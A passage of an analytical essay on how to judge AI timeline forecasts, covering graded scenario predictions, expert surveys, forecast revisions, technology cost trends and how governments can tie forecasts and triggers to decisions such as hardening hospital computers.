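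In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues graded the scenario again and put progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Some of the rise reflects faster progress, but they also dropped old predictions from the grading, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which contained the SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 compute figures. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

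Their grades for the story itself were more mixed. They thought the early 2026 chapter, about automated coding, was very accurate, but the mid-2026 chapter was much less so. As far as they could tell, the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects or made computing power an overriding priority. The leading American companies were also not secure against insiders and the best criminal hackers. The top company led its American rivals by zero to two months, instead of the three to nine in the scenario.

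In November, Lifland and colleagues updated only one part of the comparison. They calculated that the AI-driven acceleration METR had estimated at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario. In February, this quantity had been the furthest behind. It probably did grow quickly in those nine months, but uplift estimates depend so much on judgement that a swing this large also shows that neither figure is very reliable.

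Other graders have reached different verdicts from similar evidence. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that nearly everything the scenario predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September, and concluded that reality was "weeks, not months" behind. The same result sounds worse when expressed as a pace, since a one-month delay after five months of the scenario means progress at about 0.8 times the predicted rate.

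A pace below 1 is consistent with what the authors believed. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, described it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028 when the scenario came out. If the authors' probabilities were right, the world should move more slowly than the scenario about four times in five, so a pace of 0.75 is less surprising than 1.2 would have been.

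### Forecasts of tasks and events

Some forecasts describe a path in words, listing what will or won't have happened by a given date. Cotra made ten such predictions in January 2026, covering one easier and one harder task in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing each harder one. In August she scored the predictions in Planned Obsolescence, with help from two AI models.

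| Area | Easier task | Status in August | Harder task | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon like a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | Not done |
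| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent long game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper for a top journal or conference | Unclear |

The last entry is unclear only because several people doubted that AI agents could explain their mathematical work well enough for a journal. The agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with formally checked proofs. Cotra, who had expected mathematics of that quality to be unlikely before 2027, considered the forecast exceeded in spirit.

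Cotra's overall impression was that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. A rough count is less conclusive. Her probabilities imply about five successes by the end of the year, and about 60% of that period had passed. If the two certain successes, the probable one and the mathematics paper all count, AI had four successes and was moving at about 1.3 times the predicted pace. With only the two certain ones, the figure is 0.67. Cotra points out that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI than ordinary work. The wedding, a long real-world job that needs reliability and judgement, was the furthest from completion.

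The State of AI Report has the longest public record of this kind. Its editors have graded 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a score of 57% if partial hits count as half. The ten predictions from 2025 did worse than average, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

The percentage alone is a poor measure of skill, because the editors gave no probabilities. Someone who predicts that nothing unusual will happen can score 95%, while 57% could be excellent for a list of unlikely events. The editors also grade themselves, though they publish their reasons. Most of their misses got the direction right but the timing wrong. In 2018, for example, they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked that as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were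 central to American export controls.

### Whether benchmarks are easier to forecast than effects

Epoch AI concluded from the AI Digest survey that forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks and had mixed results on risks and real-world effects. This suggests that forecasters had better data on benchmarks. That may be true, but the survey is weaker evidence for it than it appears.

How the benchmark forecasts compare with the revenue forecast depends on the units. Benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, which limits the possible error in percentage points, while revenue has no such limit. In terms of odds, the Cybench forecast was off by a factor of 2.8, since 62% means odds of 1.6 to 1 and 82% means 4.6 to 1. The OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified forecasts were each off by a factor of about 1.7 or 1.8. The revenue forecast was off by a factor of 1.9, and half of that error came from the stale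 starting figure. Odds and dollars aren't fully comparable either, but by this measure only RE-Bench and FrontierMath were clearly easier to forecast than revenue, and the FrontierMath result was partly luck.

The choice of forecasters matters at least as much. Subscribers to an AI newsletter, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030, were about right on benchmarks in a year of fast progress. The LEAP panel includes many more people who expected slow progress, and its record looks almost like the reverse. Its forecasts were years too slow on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro but within a factor of 1.5 on the use of AI at work. Revenue reached the level the panel forecast for the end of 2026 about five months early. Cotra's record for 2025 resembles that of the AI Digest survey, with forecasts somewhat too high on benchmarks and far too low on revenue. In 2026, her time horizon forecast was the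 first to prove wrong.

The State of AI Report doesn't support the lesson either. In an analysis of its predictions from 2018 to 2024, those about industry, including products and adoption, scored 75%, those about research scored 63%, and those about investment and geopolitics scored only 38%. There were ten predictions about industry and four each about investment and geopolitics, so the differences could easily be chance. Still, they suggest that forecasters do better when many small decisions add up to a trend, as with sales or test scores, than when the outcome depends on one decision by a government, a board or a company's safety team. This division seems more useful than the one between benchmarks and effects.

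Nearly all of these forecasts also share one source of error. Anyone who forecast AI in 2025 had to decide, knowingly or not, whether the faster trend of 2024 would continue. It did, so forecasters who expected this now look skilful on every benchmark, while those who expected a return to the older trend look bad on all of them. Ten such benchmark results are therefore much closer to one test than to ten independent ones. If the trend had reverted, the LEAP panel might now have the better record on benchmarks, with the same forecasters and methods.

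## Judging forecasts of an arrival date

Anyone can check a five-year revenue forecast five times, but a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2045 only once, perhaps decades from now. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Without resolved forecasts, nobody can tell whether events that a forecaster gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

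Even after a forecast date has passed, people who define AGI differently may disagree about whether it has arrived. A company may also keep its strongest system private, so that outsiders learn of the milestone months late. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids some of these problems by asking when most of its panel will agree that AGI exists, but the date then depends partly on how fast the panellists change their minds.

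A few forecast dates for narrower milestones can already be checked, and some were far too late. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one 21 months later, although formal validation may take years. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted it in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". A 28-year miss on mathematics wouldn't mean that the same researchers' dates for human-level AI are also 28 years too late, because mathematics suits current training methods unusually well.

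For the large milestones, readers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how forecasters revise their dates, how older predictions turned out, whether the steps a date implies happen on time, and whether forecasters do well on questions that resolve sooner.

### How far the dates have moved

Grace and colleagues compare the years in which three waves of their survey put a 50% chance of each milestone.

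| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The two forecast dates moved 13 and 48 years earlier between the last two waves of the survey. The 2023 wave invited researchers from six publication venues instead of two, but those from the added venues gave similar answers, so the change in the sample doesn't explain the shift. The release of ChatGPT between the two waves probably explains some of it.

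The 13-year shift for HLMI and the 48-year shift for full automation are almost the same in proportion. The wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24, and the wait for full automation from 142 years to 93, so each became a little more than a third shorter. On 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both waves, the dates moved only one year earlier on average. A year had also passed, so the average wait fell by two years, or a quarter for a task that had been eight years away. Respondents seem to have shortened all their expected waits by a roughly similar factor, which moves the most distant dates by the most years.

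Medians have not moved steadily earlier over the longer run. Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 and found a median of 2040–2050 for their easier version of HLMI. The 2023 median was back to roughly the same dates. Of the 18 narrower tasks that also appeared in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer waves.

Experts within a survey wave also disagree by much more than the forecasts move between waves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the headline years depend on judgement calls about how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves. Pooling the two questions with equal weight and taking the median expert instead of the average curve gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The middle half of the experts' probabilities for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%.

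Among forecasts by individuals, *AI 2027* has had unusually frequent published revisions. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the scenario's original timelines, describes in *AI 2027 Update* (2026) how its forecasts drifted later during 2025 and then "snapped back". The median dates for automated coding were as follows.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
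| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | About mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

When the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo favoured 2028 and Lifland about 2030. They pushed their forecasts to later dates that year because progress was slightly slower than they expected and because they had built a better model. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project gave faster growth in METR's time horizons as one of the main reasons for moving its forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had cut his to 4.5. FutureSearch moved its date only from 2032 to 2031.

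The largest revision came in November, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

Many others revised their forecasts at the same time. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts now think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected revisions from several people, including the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, and noted that many sceptics remain. Most of these people were reacting to the same METR report, so if METR overestimated AI's contribution at Anthropic, their revisions all went too far.

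Sarma and colleagues make a related argument about the past five years. Surveys, prediction markets and compute models have all moved towards earlier dates, and they think this agreement between independent methods strengthens the signal. It probably does so only a little, because the people who answer surveys, trade in prediction markets and choose inputs for models all used ChatGPT and read about the same benchmark results.

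### What a revision says about the forecaster

Suppose someone gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2035 and expects to say 50% a year from now. Whatever reasons they have for expecting that change are reasons to say 50% today. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence should therefore have a current probability equal to the average of the probabilities they might give later:

P(now) = E[P(next year)]

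Individual revisions can be large. They just shouldn't have a direction that the forecaster, or anyone with the same information, could have predicted.

The rule applies to the probability of arrival by a fixed year, not to the median date. A forecaster might think that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year. The median wait is then always about six and a half years, so every year without AGI pushes the median date back by a year. The forecaster's probabilities are sound, even though the repeated delays look like excuses. The chance of arrival within ten years starts at 65%. After a year without AGI, the chance of arrival by the same date falls to 61%, but there was also a 10% chance that AGI would arrive that year and raise the probability to 100%. The average of 61% and 100%, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is still 65%.

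A sound forecaster's median should therefore drift slowly to later dates while nothing happens, and move to earlier dates only after surprising news. Both large moves described above, in the 2023 survey and in November 2026, followed news that surprised the people who changed their forecasts.

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin worked out how much a sound forecaster's probability should move. If it starts at p, the squares of all later changes, including the final jump to 0 or 1, should add up to p(1 − p) on average. Starting from 50%, the total is 0.25, which allows 25 moves of ten percentage points but fewer than three of thirty. A forecaster who never moves may be ignoring news, and one who swings by thirty points every few months is probably overreacting to it, even if the swings cancel out.

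Lifland's median date shifted later by about two years and then earlier by about two years. Three or four revisions are too few to show overreaction, and the reasons given for them differ. A proper test for overreaction would need a series of probabilities for one fixed year and one fixed milestone, but the AI Futures forecasters changed their milestone partway through, from a "superhuman coder" to the slightly easier "automated coder".

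The past shifts don't justify moving today's dates earlier by the same amount again. The survey median for HLMI moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, so nobody could have used that record to predict the 13-year jump that followed. Forecasters today also know about the jump and may have allowed for it. The evidence of a predictable error is stronger for narrower tasks, where several groups in succession have underestimated the pace of progress. But the Forecasting Research Institute found in spring 2026 that superforecasters, who had especially underestimated progress on earlier AI questions, now expected faster progress than experts did. Their median date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks at 80% reliability was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

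### What became of old predictions

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, so some of the oldest dates have passed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute paid two researchers to collect such predictions, and Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed the 95 that gave a usable timeline. They concluded that experts disagreed considerably, and that both experts and non-experts most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away. They also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed.

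The analysis needed a single year for each prediction, but many forecasters had not given one. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong describes reading extracts to interpret phrases such as "within thirty years", which might mean a range or a final date. He used only years that forecasters had named, or the midpoint of a range. This method discards any uncertainty they expressed, so a prediction of "perhaps by 2000, perhaps never" goes into the data as 2000.

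The finding about experts was wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a mistake in how the pair had built and read their spreadsheet. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, agreed and explained that he had coded the data one way while his co-author read it another way. Grace could find the mistake only because Armstrong and Sotala had published their data. People still cite the original claim as proof that expertise is worthless in this field, but the data never showed that.

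AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that, in a corrected version of the data, researchers who work specifically on AGI predicted earlier dates than other AI researchers. People who made public statements also predicted earlier dates than similar people who answered surveys. Age had almost no correlation with the predicted wait (r = −0.017), which is evidence against the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own death, in time to save them.

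The gap between public statements and surveys matters most for judging the early record. Six predictions from before 1980 were probably too early as a group, and writers often cite them as evidence that AI researchers have always been overconfident. But around 1972 the British AI pioneer Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people, and their answers suggest that most computer scientists did not expect human-level AI by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have counted this whole survey as one prediction. The field as a whole may have been fairly sensible, and the overconfidence limited to its most quotable members. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* says the probable causes are that optimists are more likely to become AI experts and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. It concludes that AI predictions are less reliable than many other kinds but may still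 be fairly informative.

The cluster of forecasts at 15 to 25 years is also less damning than it looks. A forecaster who always put the median arrival date 20 years ahead would be assuming about a 3.4% chance of arrival each year. Even if that assumption were correct, there was about a one in seven chance that AGI would not arrive in the 56 years between 1956, when the field got its name, and 2012. Its absence over that period is therefore only mild evidence against the forecaster.

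### Anthropic's forecast for early 2027

One prominent forecast is now reaching its predicted date. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It described this as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* adds that these systems could work alone for days or weeks, and that companies could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

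That description is hard to score. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt turned it into three abilities. Powerful AI could do essentially all AI research without human help, nearly all the remote research work of any one company or laboratory in most scientific fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. Greenblatt proposed calling the forecast clearly false if AI obviously had none of these abilities by the start of July 2027. Anthropic had written "we expect" in some places and "could" in others, so he had to guess the company's probability and settled on about 50%. His own estimate was 6%.

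Greenblatt didn't want to wait until 2027 for the answer, so he worked backwards from the assumption that powerful AI would finish training in March 2027. He kept the order of events in *AI 2027*, compressed the timeline to 60% of its length, and assumed reasonably smooth progress. This gives roughly the following path.

| Date | What AI does inside the company |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Speeds up research engineers 1.8 times and usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
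| June 2026 | Speeds them up almost 3 times and usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | Speeds them up about 5 times and usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | Does all or nearly all research engineering |
| February 2027 | Does all or nearly all AI research |

By early December 2026, AI was well behind this path on task length. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, just short of the path's standard for March. A comparison based on METR's tests puts AI somewhat closer to the path. Greenblatt suggested halving METR's 50% horizon to estimate the horizon inside a company. If the best models now have a horizon of about a working week, as press reports suggest, half of that is two and a half days, which the path reached around mid-April. Progress since October 2025 would then have been a little under half as fast as the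 path required.

The speed-up of engineers is harder to judge. Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4 times in April, which would put the company ahead of the path. Greenblatt estimated a speed-up of about 1.7 times for AI research work as a whole, which would probably put the company behind.

Greenblatt's alternative forecast was also too slow. He extended METR's trend to the end of 2026 and got a horizon of 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours at 80%. METR had already published an 80% horizon of just over 3 hours in May. He also argued that AI would greatly speed up AI research only once it was more capable, which he thought was some way off. If METR is right that AI accounts for most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace, a substantial speed-up came sooner than he suggested.

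If the July deadline passes without powerful AI, that would be weak evidence against Anthropic's forecasting. Suppose a reader gave equal weight to two views, one that put the chance of powerful AI by the deadline at 50% and one that put it at 6%. The weight on the first view should fall to 35% after a miss, but it would rise to 89% after a hit. A miss is weak evidence because even people who hold the first view thought it had a 50% chance of happening. The intermediate steps are therefore useful, since they provide several tests before the final one. But Greenblatt chose them, not Anthropic, so someone at the company who expected a sudden breakthrough could fairly reply that the table never described their view.

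Which forecast looks better will also depend on whether one scores the probability it gave or how far off its date was. Suppose AI becomes able to do all AI research in late 2027, as Lifland and colleagues now think quite possible, and the rest follows within months. Greenblatt's 6% would have been the better answer to the question he posed, but Anthropic would have missed by about a year, while Greenblatt in 2025 called powerful AI only "plausible in 5 years" and more likely than not within ten. A government that had planned around Anthropic's date would have been better prepared. Todd finds a similar pattern in nearer-term forecasts by AI company leaders, which were mostly a little too optimistic. Someone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done well.

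### Whether short-run accuracy identifies the better dates

If people who forecast next year's events well also agreed about the distant future, everyone else could adopt their dates. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provided a way to check whether they agree. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast both short-run events and the chance of human extinction by 2100. Of these, 89 were superforecasters and the rest were mostly experts on particular risks. They worked in teams and tried to persuade one another, but superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed widely. The median chance of extinction caused by AI was about 0.4% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

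In 2025 the institute published an accuracy report on the nearly forty short-run questions that had resolved. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both groups underestimated the pace of AI progress, superforecasters more so than experts. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
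| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad question also asked for an arrival date. The superforecasters' median was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups expected much faster progress than occurred in some climate technologies, such as capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so their errors on AI were not part of a general habit of underestimating technology.

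The report found no clear relationship between the accuracy of people's short-run forecasts and how worried they were about extinction in the long run. This is only indirect evidence about arrival dates, because people who agree on when AGI will arrive can disagree about how dangerous it will be. Most of the questions were also not about AI. But the AI Digest survey compared people by when they expected HLMI, and it also found no clear difference in accuracy.

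These results don't prove that the two skills are unrelated, because three years of events, many of them driven by the same few trends, can reveal only a strong connection. The experts' better record on AI might also be some evidence for their views on AI in general. It would be stronger evidence if they had been right for reasons that also bear on the distant future, such as how far training on checkable problems will take AI, but the forecasts alone don't include their reasons.

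### Technologies whose forecasts have come due

Engineers have recorded the costs of solar panels, transistors, chemicals and many other products for decades. Researchers can therefore make a forecast using only the data available in some past year and immediately check it against the costs recorded later.

In a 2013 paper in *PLOS ONE*, Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues compared how well six formulas forecast the costs of 62 technologies, using records of 10 to 39 years. One formula, a generalised version of Moore's law, assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Another, Wright's law, assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially, and when it does, both predict a steady yearly fall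 in cost.

Farmer and François Lafond then asked how far such forecasts should miss. In a 2016 paper in *Research Policy*, they treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with a trend. Each year it changes by a constant amount plus a random shock with standard deviation K. A forecaster averages the last m yearly changes and extends that average τ years ahead. In the simplest version of their model, the variance of the forecast error is

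K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate year by year. The second comes from the forecaster's error about the trend, which has a variance of K²/m. Extending the trend for τ years multiplies that variance by τ². With an illustrative K of 0.15, the typical miss, expressed as a ratio between forecast and result, grows as follows.

| Years ahead | With 5 years of data | With 30 years of data |
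|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.4 |

In real data, good years tend to follow good years, so Farmer and Lafond added a correction that raises the expected error at long horizons by almost 40%. They tested the corrected formula on 53 technologies and divided each forecast error by its expected size. The resulting errors followed roughly the same distribution, even for very different products. Forecasters who use the method can therefore say in advance how wrong a forecast is likely to be, which hardly anyone can do for an AGI date.

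The formula also shows how an error about the path becomes an error about a date. Suppose a product's cost falls by 10% a year, and the trend from 30 years of data puts it below some threshold in ten years. A typical miss by a factor of 1.7 equals about five years of progress, so the cost might easily cross the threshold five years early or late. For a given amount of noise, a faster trend makes the error in the date smaller.

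For AI, the τ²/m term is the more worrying one because it exceeds the other term once the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back. If the current fast trend began in 2024, there are about two years of data on it, and uncertainty about the slope would account for five sixths of the variance in a ten-year forecast. Testing AI systems weekly instead of yearly would not help much, because the estimated slope in this forecasting model depends only on the first and last values and the time between them.

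Jing Meng and colleagues compared trend models with experts in a 2021 paper in *PNAS*. They used cost forecasts for six energy technologies, which researchers had collected from experts at various times as probability ranges. They made forecasts from the same periods with versions of Moore's and Wright's laws, then compared both sets with actual costs in 2019. The models' median forecasts were closer, and their ranges were more likely to contain the true cost. But both methods underestimated progress on almost every technology, probably because government policy and growing markets had changed the industry. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models.

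This supports starting an AI forecast from the measured trend and being suspicious of experts' narrow ranges. It also fits the events of 2025 and 2026, when expert panels' forecasts fell behind benchmark trends. It does not show that path forecasts are more accurate than endpoint forecasts, because the energy experts were also making path forecasts. They estimated costs in given years, and another method of estimating those costs was more accurate. A direct test would ask the same people for a product's cost in each future year and for the date on which it will fall below a set price. If their answers were consistent, neither form could be more accurate than the other. The twofold gap between the two ways of asking AI researchers about HLMI suggests that many people's answers would be inconsistent, but none of the three studies tested this.

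Forecasts of energy and costs are easier to judge than forecasts of AGI, partly because they concern products that already exist and can be measured. Solar panels were already on sale in 1980, and a buyer could see when their price fell below a dollar a watt. AGI does not exist yet, and there is no agreed value of any measure that would mark its arrival. Farmer and Lafond also left out technologies that had not clearly improved, so the forecast errors they report come from products whose progress lasted long enough to be worth recording.

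Nuclear fusion is closer to AI in this respect. Physicists measure progress in fusion with the triple product, which combines a plasma's density, its temperature and how long it holds its heat. From about 1970 until the 1990s, this measure doubled roughly every two years, as fast as the number of transistors on a chip. Someone who extended that trend in 1995 would have expected a self-sustaining plasma in the early 2000s. Progress then depended on building a much larger machine, ITER, whose planned start slipped from 2016 to the 2030s.

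## Tying forecasts to decisions

Ministers can't wait for forecasters to agree, and often don't need to. How good a forecast has to be depends on the decision it supports, so planners should list their decisions before looking for forecasts. For each decision, they should estimate how long it would take to carry out and the consequences of acting too early or too late. The lead times below are invented.

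| Decision | Lead time | Cost of acting too early | Cost of acting too late | What the planner needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train government AI testers | 2 years | Small | Officials can't judge new models | Neither a date nor a path |
| Repair hospital computers | 1 year | Idle defences | Attacks on hospitals | A path for AI hacking ability |
| Retrain office workers | 3 years | Empty courses | Unemployment without help | A path for job losses |
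| Build a power station | 8 years | Unused capacity | Shortages | A rough date |

Sarma and colleagues sort policies in much the same way. They argue that technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems and ways to track progress are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, so a government can start on them without first settling on a date. Strict near-term safety requirements rest on the assumption that timelines are short, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs rests on the assumption that they are long. Officials should state such assumptions openly and plan to revisit them.

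Many decisions also need to be split into steps that can wait and steps that must start early. Retraining can wait until job losses appear in the statistics, but a government needs years to pass the laws, set aside the money and find the teachers. Sarma and colleagues therefore want governments to build that capacity in advance.

People who expect AGI soon often argue that preparing too little does far more harm than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues also give the opposing case. Badly designed rules favour large companies over startups and can hold back defensive uses of AI, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. Taken to an extreme, the argument for preparing more would justify almost any precaution. Settling this dispute for a particular decision requires numerical estimates of the harm from both mistakes.

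### A worked case

Suppose a health ministry wants to repair its hospitals' computers before AI agents can break into them unaided. It tests agents on copies of hospital networks, and the best one has a 50% time horizon of 5 hours. The ministry's security staff think the danger begins at a horizon of 320 hours, about two months of an expert's work.

The numbers in this example are invented, but the growth rates are realistic. *AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, 2026), a British planning document, cites METR horizons of about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. That implies a doubling about every three months, compared with METR's original estimate of seven months. In the example, the ministry considers doubling times of three, four and six months, under which the danger arrives in 18, 24 and 36 months. It also considers a path where the horizon levels off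 at 30 hours and the danger never arrives. It gives the four-month path a 40% chance and each of the others 20%.

The repairs take 12 months and cost $150 million. Each month that finished defences stand idle costs $4 million, and each month that hospitals are exposed costs $40 million. A false alarm wastes only $100 million of the repair budget, because the other $50 million still buys protection against ordinary criminals. If the ministry misses the alarm and starts repairs only after the first big attack, hospitals are exposed for a year, which costs $480 million.

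If the only choices were to start now or wait for an attack, starting now would be worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeded 100/(100 + 480), or about 17%. Whether the chance is 40% or 70% then makes no difference to the minister's decision. Another minister, for whom the two mistakes are equally bad, should start only if the chance exceeds 50%, so two people can accept the same forecast and rightly act differently.

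The ministry can also wait for a trigger, an observable value agreed in advance at which it starts work. If it reviews the test results every three months, it may learn up to three months late that agents have reached the trigger. The trigger therefore has to cover the lead time L plus the review interval R. With a danger level θ and a doubling time D, it is

w = θ × 2^(−(L + R)/D)

On the fastest path, the trigger is 320 × 2⁻⁵, or 10 hours. If a ministry reviewed only once a year, the trigger would be 1.25 hours, which the agents have already passed, so the ministry would have to start now.

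The table shows the cost of each plan on each path, in millions of dollars, excluding the repair bill that comes with every plan if the danger occurs. Plans that use a trigger are subject to the full three-month delay.

| Start of repairs | Doubles in 3 months | Doubles in 4 months | Doubles in 6 months | Levels off | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 24 | 48 | 96 | 100 | 63 |
| In month 6 | 0 | 24 | 72 | 100 | 44 |
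| In month 12 | 240 | 0 | 48 | 100 | 78 |
| At 10 hours | 0 | 20 | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| At 20 hours | 120 | 4 | 36 | 100 | 53 |
| At 40 hours | 240 | 120 | 12 | 0 | 98 |
| In two stages, from 10 hours | 0 | 20 | 36 | 20 | 19 |

A planner who subtracted the lead time from the central date of 24 months would start in month 12, at an average cost of $78 million. One who planned for the earliest plausible date would start in month 6 and do almost as well as with the best single trigger. A range of dates, used carefully, can therefore provide most of the benefit of tracking the path of capabilities.

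The indicator becomes much more valuable when the ministry can divide the work. In the two-stage plan, the ministry spends the first six months and $20 million listing vulnerable machines and signing contracts, then checks the horizon again. On the two faster paths, the horizon is about 80 or 48 hours by then, and the ministry continues at once. If the horizon is still below 40 hours, the ministry waits until it reaches 40. The average cost falls by half. The worst outcome costs $36 million instead of $100 million, so the plan also suits officials who don't trust the probabilities.

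American officials did not stage their decisions this way in 1976. After a soldier died of swine flu, President Ford asked Congress to pay for vaccinating the whole population. More than 40 million people received the vaccine, but the pandemic never came, and the government stopped the programme after some recipients developed a paralysing nerve disorder. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the next administration, criticised officials for deciding more than they had to and for making no preparations to reconsider. The government could have made the vaccine and stored it until the virus spread.

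The ministry should also check which assumptions affect its choice of trigger. A 40-hour trigger would cost less than a 10-hour one only if the ministry put the chance of levelling off at about 50% or higher. Measurement errors matter more. If the test shows only half the agents' true horizon, the 10-hour trigger works like a 20-hour one, and the cost on the fastest path rises from nothing to $120 million. If the ministry suspects that its test misses some abilities, it should choose a lower trigger, or add a second indicator and start when either one reaches its trigger value.

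### Triggers or trip wires

Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for reassessing plans. They suggest, for example, that officials revise scenarios with long timelines when AI can complete multiweek software projects on its own, or when it substantially automates more than half of AI research. But they advise against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people argue about what they mean when AI reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

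Redwood Research has already reported that agents often complete very large software tasks when the results are easy to check. One official could say that this meets the condition in the software projects example, while another could object that ordinary projects are harder to check. A usable trigger therefore has to specify the kind of task, the success rate and who does the testing.

Sarma and colleagues support their caution by noting that AI has passed professional examinations and saturated difficult benchmarks without any single milestone changing policy dramatically. That history could equally support agreeing on responses in advance, since few governments had decided what they would do when AI passed a law exam. The hospital case suggests a compromise, in which the cheap first stage starts automatically and the minister decides whether to start the expensive one.

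Sarma and colleagues link each indicator they suggest watching to a question on which forecasters disagree. For instance, the share of AI research that machines do bears on whether progress will speed itself up. They rate trends in compute and investment as robust signals and specific arrival dates as weak ones. These ratings cover how consistent and independent a signal is, but not how well it predicts. Even a well-measured quantity can still pick out the wrong models, as the compute thresholds in law show.

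### Conditional forecasts

Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because forecasts seldom show how a decision would affect the outcome. Suppose the health minister hears that there is a 20% chance of a major AI attack on hospitals by 2029. The forecasters also think there is a 50% chance that the minister will pay for the repairs. Their 20% is then an average of two conditional probabilities:

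P(attack) = 0.5 × P(attack, if repaired) + 0.5 × P(attack, if not repaired)

The 20% could be an average of 5% with repairs and 35% without, which would make the repairs very valuable, or it could be 20% either way, which would make them useless. The minister needs both conditional numbers because the average includes a guess about what the minister will do. If forecasters expect the minister to act, they will give a low probability of attack, which the minister might mistake for a reason not to act.

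Conditional questions come in pairs, one assuming that an event happens and the other that it doesn't. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), which tests whether AI forecasters contradict themselves, includes a pair about whether the space industry's annual revenue will exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027. The condition is that the Democrats win a majority in the US House of Representatives in 2026. The unconditional probability must lie between the two answers, so the pair can also be used to quickly check whether a human forecaster is consistent.

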